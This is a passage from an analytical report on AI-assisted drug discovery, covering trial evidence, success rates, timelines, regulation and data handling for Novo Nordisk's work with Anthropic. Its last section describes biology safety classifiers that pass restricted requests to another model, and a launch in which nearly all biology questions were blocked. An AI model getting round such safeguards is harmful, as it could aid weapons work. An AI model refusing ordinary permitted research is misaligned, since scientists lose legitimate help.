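However, each group had only 17 or 18 patients. The trial paper in *Nature Medicine* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data, of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the high dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. These ranges overlap, and by a rough calculation the difference is just short of statistical significance. Two patients' readings had changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment. In groups this small, an error of that size in one patient would move the average by about 35 mL.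 Insilico repeated the analysis without those two patients.

Side effects occurred at similar rates in all groups and were mostly mild or moderate. The side effects that led patients to stop treatment were mainly liver problems and diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Data on quality of life were inconclusive, AJMC reported.

Insilico called the trial the industry's first clinical proof of concept for AI-driven drug discovery, but Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said larger groups of patients would have to confirm the findings. Blood tests gave some further support, since levels of proteins involved in scarring fell in the high-dose group and the changes tracked those in lung function. But Ren and colleagues had found that rentosertib also blocks several other kinases involved in scarring, though less strongly than TNIK, so if the drug works, blocking TNIK may be only part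 of the reason.

On 9 September 2026, a week before Novo's announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) said that the first patient had received the drug in a Phase 3 trial. If the trial succeeds, it will be much stronger evidence that AI can choose a good target.

### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, which affects an estimated 64 million people (Everson, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that immune cells use to respond to IL-23, one of the main signals behind the disease. The American biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought it for $4 billion upfront.

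AI did not find the target, TYK2. Chu notes in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* that BMS already had a TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, the first of its kind. Studies of inherited TYK2 variants had also pointed to the enzyme's role in psoriasis.

Nimbus designed the molecule with the help of machine learning and physics-based simulation. The simulation models the atoms of the protein, the compound and the surrounding water to calculate how much more tightly one version of the compound binds than another. It is accurate for many compounds but slow, so chemists can train a faster model on its results and use that to sort through many more. The same calculations can also help chemists find a compound that does not affect three proteins closely related to TYK2, which do other jobs in the body.

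People disagree about whether this counts as AI. The simulation applies known physics and doesn't learn from data, so "designed with computers, including some machine learning" would be more accurate than "designed by AI".

In a Phase 3 trial that compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 13.9% on Sotyktu (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). That is about one more patient with clear skin for every four or five treated with zasocitinib instead of Sotyktu. Linda Stein Gold, the dermatologist who led the trial, attributed the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it blocks IL-23.

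This trial is unusually informative because both drugs act on the same target, so the difference in their results must come from the molecules or their doses. The trial is good evidence that Nimbus made a better compound than BMS did.

It is weaker evidence that Nimbus needed AI to do so, because later drugs often improve on the first in their class. Novo's semaglutide works on the same target as its older drug liraglutide, and in a direct comparison patients lost 15.8% of their weight on semaglutide and 6.4% on liraglutide. Novo's chemists designed semaglutide years before modern AI.

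Drugs found with the same kind of method can also fail. Schrödinger, the software company that worked with Nimbus on zasocitinib, stopped developing its own cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drugmakers.

### REC-994: early promise that faded

Recursion, an American company, hoped that REC-994 would become the first drug for cerebral cavernous malformation. In this disease, clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain, where they can bleed and cause seizures or strokes.

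To look for a treatment, scientists at the University of Utah, including Recursion's co-founder Chris Gibson, switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood-vessel cells and photographed the cells. They then added about 2,100 known drugs and compounds, one at a time, and used software to see which ones made the cells look healthy again. A compound called tempol, which became REC-994, did well in the images and in later tests, including tests in mice.

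In this case, software helped find a new use for an old compound from its visible effects on cells, rather than choosing a target or designing a molecule. This approach can work even when nobody knows which protein to target, but cells in a dish may look healthier for reasons that don't help a patient.

Recursion tested a drug for a rare brain disease in a Phase 2 trial with 62 participants, who took 200 mg, 400 mg or a placebo. The drug met the trial's main goal, which was safety. But after a year, neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*.

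The brain scan results were more encouraging. RTTNews reported that the abnormal areas shrank in 50% of patients on 400 mg and 28% of those on placebo. With about 20 people in each group, the difference is only four or five patients. Recursion (2025) called the signals promising and continued the trial.

The trend did not last in patients who stayed on 400 mg, according to a Recursion statement reproduced in Alliance to Cure's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025). It also did not appear in patients who switched from the placebo to 400 mg. If the drug had caused the first year's changes, those patients should have improved too. Global Genes, a rare-disease organisation, reported that the patients' course could not be distinguished from the disease's natural history. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

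The patient group Alliance to Cure took over development of REC-994 a year later. In *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, the group says it will use the trial's data and stored samples to look for patients who may have responded.

REC-994 is a reason to be cautious about rentosertib, because the encouraging results for both drugs came from small groups in trials designed mainly to test safety. Rentosertib's evidence is somewhat better, since lung function is a standard measure of its disease and the blood tests were consistent with the lung results. But patients took rentosertib for only 12 weeks, and the trend with REC-994 lasted a year before it disappeared.

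| Drug | Did AI find the target? | Did AI design the molecule? | Did AI make success more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Yes, with filters set by scientists | Yes, with further work by chemists | Unknown until larger trials finish |
| Zasocitinib | No | Partly, alongside physics-based simulation | Plausible for the molecule, but one drug can't show it |
| REC-994 | No | No, it was an existing compound | No sign of it, since the drug failed |

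### Success rates across many drugs

The newest count comes from the IQVIA Institute, part of a company that runs clinical trials and sells data to drugmakers. It compared "AI-enabled" programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. According to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1 over the latest three-year period, a substantially higher rate than for the others. In Phase 2 they did about as well as the others. Too few had finished Phase 3 to compare.

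IQVIA counted a programme as AI-enabled only if it could verify that AI was involved, which is stricter than accepting a company's label. The definition is still broad:

- In the largest share of programmes, AI helped to design a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew.
- In a smaller share, AI helped to find the target.
- In a handful, it did both, as with rentosertib.
- In some others, AI helped only to choose which disease or patients to treat.

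Roland calls the group "relatively small". Neither his article nor the public summary of the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) gives the number of programmes, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 75% might be due to chance.

Most earlier articles relied on a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) of drugs from companies built around AI. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, reports that 21 of 24 molecules had succeeded in Phase 1 by the end of 2023. The Phase 2 success rate was about 40%, but with only four successes among ten molecules, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

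BCG treated 40% as roughly the normal rate. PitchBook, which analyses investments, compared it with an industry average of 29% and saw an improvement, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Ten results are too few to settle whether 40% is better than normal.

Both counts show higher success in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, plausibly because Phase 1 results depend mainly on the molecule, while Phase 2 results also depend on the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but does not yet reduce the risk of choosing the wrong target. PitchBook suggested instead that better targets might explain the Phase 1 results. That seems unlikely, because a Phase 1 trial in healthy volunteers gives very little evidence of whether a target matters in a disease.

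The Phase 1 advantage may also come partly from the choice of projects. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on established biology and on chemistry less likely to cause safety problems. If other small companies take on riskier targets, AI-enabled programmes will look better even if the AI adds nothing. IQVIA matched companies by type and size, which doesn't remove this difference. The mix of diseases also affects the comparison, since cancer drugs fail more often than most.

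A company also has some control over what counts as success, because moving a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2 is partly a business decision. A small company with one promising candidate has a strong reason to continue. Roland argues that if weak AI-discovered drugs were simply getting through Phase 1, more of them should fail in Phase 2, and IQVIA did not see that. This is a good answer to part of the worry, but IQVIA's sample may be too small to reveal a modest drop in Phase 2 success rates.

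There is therefore moderate evidence that AI helps make molecules that pass Phase 1, but little evidence so far that it makes a drug more likely to help patients.

### Has any of these drugs won approval?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug with an AI-discovered target or an AI-designed molecule when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. None appears to have been approved since.

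Zasocitinib is the closest of these drugs to approval. The FDA accepted Takeda's application for a faster priority review, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The application draws on Phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, and pharmaphorum expects a decision in mid-March 2027. If the FDA approves the drug, journalists will probably call it the first approved AI drug, but whether that is accurate will depend on how much of the work behind its discovery counts as AI.

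AI has helped find a new use for an approved drug. In early 2020 BenevolentAI, a British company, looked for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19 by searching a large database of medical facts, many extracted from scientific papers. The company suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill sold by Lilly. Large trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved this use in 2022. Scientists had discovered the drug years earlier without BenevolentAI's software.

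### How far this carries over to Novo

Most of these drugs came from software built for a single task, such as ranking genes, designing small molecules or comparing pictures of cells. Claude can run such software, but the trial results don't show how well a general language model would choose targets or molecules. No drug with a target chosen by a general AI agent appears to have completed a Phase 2 trial.

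Baricitinib is probably the closest precedent for what Novo wants from Claude, because the suggestion to use it came from connecting facts in many papers. PandaOmics also used scientific text as part of its ranking. Both cases make it plausible that a model that processes many papers could find something scientists had missed. But baricitinib already had a safety record, and doctors could test it in patients within months, while Novo would have to wait years to learn whether a new target was right.

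The existing results also come from older software. A drug that finished Phase 1 in 2025 usually became a candidate in 2023 or earlier, when language models were far weaker than they are now. Current models may be much better at choosing targets, but trials can't confirm this yet, and Novo will be using newer models by the time they do.

The advantage in Phase 1 may be worth less to Novo than to a small company. According to Roland, most of the AI-related research deals drugmakers signed in 2025 were for discovery, mainly of small molecules. Novo, however, has worked mainly with peptides and proteins. Semaglutide's failure in Alzheimer's disease also had little to do with how well people tolerated the drug. To prevent a failure like that, AI would have to improve the choice of target or disease, where the evidence is weakest.

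On the day Novo and Anthropic announced their agreement, Axios published *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), with the summary "Rhetoric is no substitute for results." The result most relevant to Novo will probably come from rentosertib's Phase 3 trial, even if zasocitinib gets more attention. The trial will show whether a target that AI picked from a long list can lead to a drug that helps patients, while an approval for zasocitinib would confirm that computers can help improve a molecule for a known target.

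## How much development time AI could save

Vas Narasimhan, the Novartis chief executive and an Anthropic board member, estimates that a new medicine takes about 12 years to develop. At the Claude Science launch in June 2026, he said AI could cut this to seven or eight years. Amodei hopes for much more, a century of medical progress in a decade. They differ mainly over how long it will take to understand the human body well enough to need fewer slow experiments.

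### The 12-year calculation

MedCity News reported that Narasimhan divided the 12 years into three kinds of delay. Information latency is the time scientists spend finding out what is already known, which he thought AI could cut almost to zero. Operational latency is the time a large company needs to organise trials and experiments, which he thought AI could reduce significantly. He said "we're stuck with" biological latency, which makes up about 60% of the total.

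In a 12-year programme, biology therefore takes 7.2 years and other delays take 4.8. If AI removes a share *r* of those other delays, the programme takes 7.2 + 4.8 × (1 − *r*) years.

| What AI changes | Years from start to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1 |
| Halves the non-biological delays | 9.6 | 1.25 times |
| Removes 83% of them | 8 | 1.5 times |
| Removes all of them | 7.2 | 1.67 times |
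| Halves them and cuts biology by a quarter | 7.8 | 1.54 times |
| Removes them all and halves biology | 3.6 | 3.33 times |

If the biology takes as long as it does now, an AI that did all the reading, planning and paperwork instantly would make the programme at most 1.67 times as fast. To cut the programme to eight years, AI would have to remove nearly all the other delays, and to cut it to seven, it would also have to speed up the biology a little. Narasimhan's estimate is therefore close to the best result possible under his assumptions.

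The 60% is a rough figure from a talk. The maximum speed-up would be 2 times if biology took half of the time, and about 1.4 times if it took 70%.

Removing a task shortens development only if the task is on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay postpones approval. If NovoScribe saves 12 weeks on a report that is on this path, a 12-year programme becomes about 2% shorter. Reports on early trials are less likely to be on it, because a company can start planning the next trial once it has the main results.

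In November, Narasimhan gave the *Financial Times* somewhat lower figures, according to Stenlund's *Novartis vd* (2026). He expected AI to cut development from 12 years to eight within a decade. He said it had helped most before human trials, a stage of about four years that it could shorten by up to two. The rest of the four-year saving would have to come from human trials and approval.

Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, doubts that AI will save much time in clinical trials. He told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects it to help with statistics and medical writing once patients have enrolled, but not much with the harder work of setting up hundreds or thousands of trial sites and finding patients for them.

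### What drugmakers say they have saved

The calculation treats biological latency as fixed, which may be too strict. Novo said in November that AI had cut the number of design, make and test cycles for new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. If the cycles run one after another, the total time falls from about 64 weeks to 12, saving about a year.

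A year is about 8% of a 12-year programme, and some of it is spent waiting for biological results, since testing a molecule usually requires an experiment in cells or animals. AI can't make cells grow faster, but if it predicts well, the team needs fewer experiments. It is unclear which projects Novo's figures cover or whether the resulting molecules are as good as earlier ones. The September agreement with Anthropic probably contributed little to those figures.

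Novartis told Reuters that its average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. Sanofi, a French drugmaker, said it had saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma drug, because an AI-enabled analysis of early data let it skip a dose-finding study. Companies normally choose the dose during Phase 2, so this saving probably came from human testing, the stage where the most time could be saved. But if the dose turns out to be wrong, Sanofi could lose more time in later trials than it saved.

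These are all companies' accounts of their own results, and the starting points vary. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Fiona Marshall, who leads research at Novartis, suggested AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery timeline. But Narasimhan says all the work before human trials takes only four years, so the two must be measuring different things. Marshall agreed with him that AI can't bypass human safety trials.

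Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago, worked on a count that found 129 AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing in March 2026. He expects that number to rise sharply over the next few years. But he told Reuters he didn't think regulators would approve these drugs any sooner than others, because human trials and regulatory review would still hold them up.

### Why the success rate may matter more

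In June, Narasimhan also said that AI could double the share of candidates that win approval, from about 8% to 16%. That would cut the number of candidates a company has to take into human trials for each approved drug from 12.5 to 6.25. His November figure was 12%, or 8.3 candidates per approved drug.

Suppose a company starts human trials of five candidates a year. At an 8% success rate, it gets two approved drugs every five years. If AI cuts the programme to 7.2 years and changes nothing else, each drug arrives nearly five years sooner, but the company still gets only two every five years. If AI doubles the success rate instead, the company gets four drugs in the same period.

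Faster development is valuable because a patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so a year saved before approval can add a year of sales before cheaper copies arrive. Staff who finish sooner can also start another project. But if the drug has the wrong target, working faster only means that it fails sooner.

Success rates from the trade group BIO show where a doubling could come from. BIO's Phase 1 success rate is 52%, compared with IQVIA's 75% for AI-enabled programmes. Using IQVIA's figure and leaving BIO's other rates unchanged raises the overall rate from 8% to about 11%, close to Narasimhan's November figure. This mixes two datasets, so it is only a rough guide.

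Improving Phase 1 alone can't raise the approval rate to 16%, because only about 15% of candidates would win approval even if all of them passed Phase 1. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58% would be enough on its own, and better drug targets would help most in that phase.

A more formal analysis supports this. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a paper led by the chemist Andreas Bender, compared the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development. Shaywitz (2026), who co-wrote the paper, reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that improving clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect. He writes that much AI work instead goes into finding compounds that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for it.

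Narasimhan, who thinks AI has largely not solved the choice of target, expected the higher success rate to come from better safety predictions and better molecules, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. In November he said targets are so hard because scientists understand little of what happens in the human body, which he estimated at about 5%. They understand a much larger share of code and language, so an AI model has far more to learn from in those fields. The comparison is fair, though the 5% is a guess because nobody can measure what remains unknown.

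Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, adds that AI improves fastest when it gets quick, cheap and accurate feedback, which drugmakers don't get on their choice of target. As Shaywitz describes her argument, the industry is getting good at making drugs that act on a chosen target, but it often chooses the wrong target.

Laboratory tests give faster feedback, but they help only if they predict what will happen in people, a quality that Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, calls predictive validity. In *The predictive validity crisis*, Scannell and Singh (2025) report that drug discovery costs 100 times as much per approved drug as in 1950, despite huge advances in biology and computing, and blame a decline in predictive validity. If a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease is misleading, an AI trained on its data will mostly find treatments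 that work in mice rather than in people. Scannell says in Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that such data would only produce wrong answers faster.

Shaywitz points out that a drug can also fail in Phase 2 because too little of it reaches the right tissue, or because the trial was badly designed. AI could therefore raise the Phase 2 success rate somewhat without choosing better targets. But it can't get a well-made drug to work if the drug's target has no role in the disease.

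### Amodei's case for a century in a decade

Amodei set out his reasoning in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024. His forecast covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. His argument has four steps:

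1. A few discoveries, roughly one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are methods for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR.
2. The supply of talented researchers limits these discoveries more than the time experiments take. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.
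3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel. The AI would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments by robots or people.
4. Discoveries could therefore come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

Amodei accepts that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed". He doubts that AI could fit a century into one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and scientists have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn from them.

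His claim could therefore hold with each programme running at most 1.67 times faster. A company that runs ten programmes in parallel can get ten times as many drugs, even if each still takes 7.2 years.

Amodei's tenfold increase fits his timetable of a century's progress in a decade only if testing a drug also becomes much faster. Suppose regulators normally approve 50 new drugs a year, so a century of progress means 5,000. If a programme takes 7.2 years, drugs already in development supply about 360 of these. The other 4,640 must come from programmes started in the first 2.8 years, so companies would have to start them at 33 times the normal rate. If a programme took only one year, companies could keep starting them for nine years, and 11 times the normal rate would be enough.

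Shorter programmes also speed up learning. Scientists can use the results of one drug to design the next only once in a decade if each takes 7.2 years, but several times if each takes a year.

Amodei expects faster testing. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, so only a huge study can distinguish their benefit from chance. He is right that more effective drugs need smaller trials. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the benefit needs about a quarter as many. He cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which won approval in nine months, and thinks that highly effective drugs could take about a year from start to finish. He also hopes that AI will produce cell models, animal models or simulations that predict human results more accurately, so that companies need fewer rounds of trials.

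For this to happen, the 7.2 years of biology in the calculation would have to shrink to less than one year. Removing the other delays and halving the time spent on biology would still leave 3.6 years. Companies would need to run far fewer experiments per drug, get results from each one much sooner, and persuade regulators to accept the evidence.

Amodei repeated his forecast in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. In a video for investors, he promised that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's within a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. He was a little more careful in the essay, where he expected some rare, difficult cancers to persist. Anthropic benefits if investors believe him. Aliza Apple, who runs Lilly's TuneLab, told Reuters that claims about curing all disease overstate what AI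 can do now.

### Why a better drug can still need a long trial

Amodei said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Teslo replies that Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed.

Her best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Partly as a result, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase 3. But fractures are fairly rare, so a trial typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

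A drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need a smaller trial, as Amodei's argument implies. The company would still have to wait for enough fractures to occur in the comparison group.

Surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait. These are early measurements that reliably predict a later outcome, as bone density does for fractures. AI could help find more of them. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials, in which the science was less of an obstacle than the fact that different companies held the data and nobody had much reason to pay for a measure every competitor could then use.

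Regulators could also save time by changing their rules. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that sites there can start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

Saving even a little time could be important. Teslo cites research estimating that each year cut from the time a drug takes to reach the market raises investment in drug research by 7 to 23%, so faster trials might lead companies to work on diseases they now avoid.

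Safety testing is another obstacle to the one-year trial. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. A more effective drug doesn't lower that number. Some harms also take months or years to appear, which matters most for drugs that people take for life. The Covid-19 vaccines are a poor guide because people needed only a few doses, and infections were so common during the pandemic that the trials quickly had enough cases to compare.

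Novo's obesity drugs have the same problem. In the 68-week semaglutide trial, the drug outperformed the placebo by so much that the difference must have been obvious long before the end. The remaining months showed how much weight people would eventually lose and whether they would have serious side effects, as some patients did on rimonabant.

Narasimhan thinks regulators might relax their requirements if researchers could show that they can confidently predict how a drug will behave in people, according to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观* (赵, 2026). Amodei hopes for much the same, but Narasimhan expects learning enough about the body to take much longer. Regulators would also want to see such predictions hold up in completed trials before agreeing to shorter ones, so the first drugs developed this way would probably still need trials of the usual length.

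## Data protection, regulators and access to the models

Novo has promised "robust data governance and human oversight". Privacy law, drug regulators and Anthropic's terms set some of what that promise must cover, and Novo has to decide the rest. The collaboration also depends on which models Novo can use. When Novo signed the agreement, Anthropic did not allow drug research on its most capable general model. Three months earlier, Anthropic had switched off the previous version of that model for every customer because of a US government order.

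### Patient data and unpublished compounds

The law is strictest about patient data. Hospitals replace trial participants' names with codes, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, coded health data generally still counts as personal data because someone can match the code to the name. Novo needs a legal basis for each use of this data and a binding contract with any supplier that receives it, and should send the supplier only what the task requires.

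Trial reports include short accounts of deaths and serious side effects, which can reveal more about individual patients than tables of averages. If an account describes a 34-year-old woman with a rare bleeding disorder who had a stroke at a small Danish hospital, her neighbours might recognise her. Novo could remove such details before Claude reads the text, but someone has to be responsible for it.

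Unpublished compounds are mainly commercial secrets. In Europe a company generally can't patent a compound that is already public. Showing a compound to a supplier in confidence doesn't make it public, but a leak could.

As of May 2026, Anthropic's standard commercial terms, dated June 2025, barred it from training models on customers' content, according to the *Provision record* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. European customers contract with Anthropic Ireland, according to the same site, so Novo's contract would be with a company inside the EU. An archived version of the terms also bars customers from using the service to train competing AI models without Anthropic's approval. That could stop Novo from training its own research assistant on Claude's answers, but probably not from building a model that predicts how long a peptide lasts in the blood. Novo may have negotiated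 different terms.

Anthropic can keep data without training on it. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring customers to let it store their data for 30 days so it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the requirement carried "real costs for us with customers".

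Anthropic has since worked with more than 100 customers to develop an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs on them, but by default the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the system would reach customers in phases from autumn 2026, and that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention in the meantime.

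Data retention rules are stricter for Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer restrictions on biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 30-day retention as the default, with an interim exception only for some customers in its cybersecurity programme. A Novo scientist who gained access to the better biology tool might therefore have to let Anthropic retain more confidential material.

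### Records and responsibility

Claude Science records how it made each output. IntuitionLabs advises research teams to also log the exact model version, the time and any "fallback", in which a safeguard passes a request to a less capable model.

Falling back to another model partway through a task could distort a ranking. Suppose Claude assesses 20 obesity genes and its safeguards pass the safety questions about three of them to another model. Those three might score differently because the second model is more cautious or worse at the task. A scientist who saw only the final list wouldn't know that two models had produced it. Running all 20 again on one model would show whether the switch had affected the order.

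Records may also determine who can claim an invention, because American courts and the European Patent Office accept only human inventors. If Claude suggests the change that makes a molecule work, Novo will want evidence of what its chemists contributed.

The archived terms make the customer responsible for deciding where people should review Claude's output. The most useful thing Novo could do is make one person responsible for each important decision. A biologist who has to sign off on a target has good reason to ask why genetics counted for half the score, whereas each member of an eight-person committee can assume that someone else asked.

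International guidance calls for a lead investigator or the company's responsible medical officer to sign clinical trial reports. No drug regulator requires a signature for the choice of a drug target, so Novo would have to make that rule itself.

### What regulators examine

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, for companies that rely on AI when they seek its decisions on medicines. It covers AI that produces information about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes work such as drafting an application, as long as the AI doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

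The European Medicines Agency (EMA) takes a similar view in its 2024 reflection paper on AI in the life cycle of medicines. It considers the use of AI in drug discovery low-risk because a poor model mostly harms the company using it. But if the results become part of the evidence for approval, the EMA expects the company to follow the principles for preclinical development.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. Under the principles, companies should define exactly what a model is for, match their checks to the risk, document their data and keep monitoring the model after they start using it. The principles aren't law, but reviewers are likely to ask about the points they cover.

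The EU AI Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that Novo trained only to predict the stability of peptides should qualify. Claude does not qualify, because Anthropic sells it for almost every kind of work. Claude Science is a harder case because it is a research application that runs on the same general models. The exemption makes little difference to Novo for now, because the Act's strictest requirements apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and not to ranking drug targets or drafting trial reports.

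The Act may still affect trial reports through its transparency rules. To comply with them, Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in text from models released after 2 August 2026 and offers regulators a tool to detect it. An EMA reviewer could therefore find out that Claude had probably written part of a report. The watermark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, and its presence would not mean that the text was wrong.

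### Two cases: a target list and a trial report

No drug regulator would review a list of obesity targets that Claude ranked for Novo. If the first gene on the list is the wrong target, Novo loses time and money, but any drug aimed at it must still pass laboratory and animal tests before people take it.

If Novo later used AI output as evidence, regulators would want to know how it had tested the model. For example, Novo might cite a model's prediction that the drug won't harm the heart as a reason to skip an animal study, or use a model to decide which patients can join a trial. Regulators may ask for this more often, since the FDA announced in April 2025 that it would start to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and accept more evidence from computer models.

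NovoScribe drafts text around tables that statisticians have already made. The FDA's draft guidance does not cover this kind of drafting, but regulators read the finished trial report closely and Novo is responsible for any error in it. The EMA advises companies to closely supervise language models used for product information, such as patient leaflets. Its reason, that the models write plausible text that can be wrong or incomplete, also applies to trial reports.

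Novo would cross into the guidance if Claude helped to produce the results. Suppose a participant in an obesity trial reports that she "felt very low". Claude could classify this as depression or as tiredness, and thousands of such choices make up the table of side effects. The FDA's draft has seven steps, which would apply roughly like this:

1. Novo defines the question. Which participants had symptoms of depression?
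2. It defines the model's role. Claude proposes a category and two doctors check it.
3. It assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. The doctors reduce Claude's influence, but missing depression could be very serious, as rimonabant showed.
4. It plans a test, perhaps on 2,000 descriptions from old trials that doctors have already classified.
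5. It runs the test.
6. It records the results and any departure from the plan.
7. It decides whether Claude is good enough for this role. If not, it can add checks or give Claude a smaller part.

The EMA considers a model part of the statistical analysis if it interprets trial data, and for late-stage trials it expects the company to freeze the model in advance. That is difficult with a model that a supplier hosts and regularly replaces. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, while a single obesity trial can last 68 weeks. Novo would need Anthropic to promise to keep the tested version available, or to allow time to test a replacement.

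### Why Anthropic restricts biology requests

Some knowledge that helps make a medicine could also help make a weapon. Scientists have to grow a germ to produce a live vaccine against it. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and argues that people with harmful aims can disguise their requests as ordinary research.

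Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement, in their 2026 threat assessment, that several countries probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, adds evidence from several benchmarks that successive models are getting better at biology, including laboratory troubleshooting. Some newer models scored lower than older ones because they refused risky tasks, but the overall trend was upward.

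There is a good case for restrictions, because helping with a biological weapon could kill many people, while blocking a legitimate request delays a scientist. But Anthropic has to choose where the restrictions begin, and drug research is close to that point.

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable and its output. When a classifier detects a restricted topic, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. At its launch on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

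In August Anthropic cut these fallbacks by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Restrictions remained on virology, toxicology and molecular design. They excluded much of Novo's work, since every drug candidate needs toxicology. Anthropic said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Fable 5.1, released two weeks before the agreement with Novo, had the same limit, so under the ordinary rules Novo's scientists would have had to use Opus for drug discovery. The limit affected the software part of the agreement much less, because the biology safeguards don't apply to ordinary programming.

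### The risk level and access for approved researchers

Anthropic's safety policy sets a lower risk threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. Opus 5.5 therefore needs safeguards, even though Anthropic offers it as the safer choice for biology.

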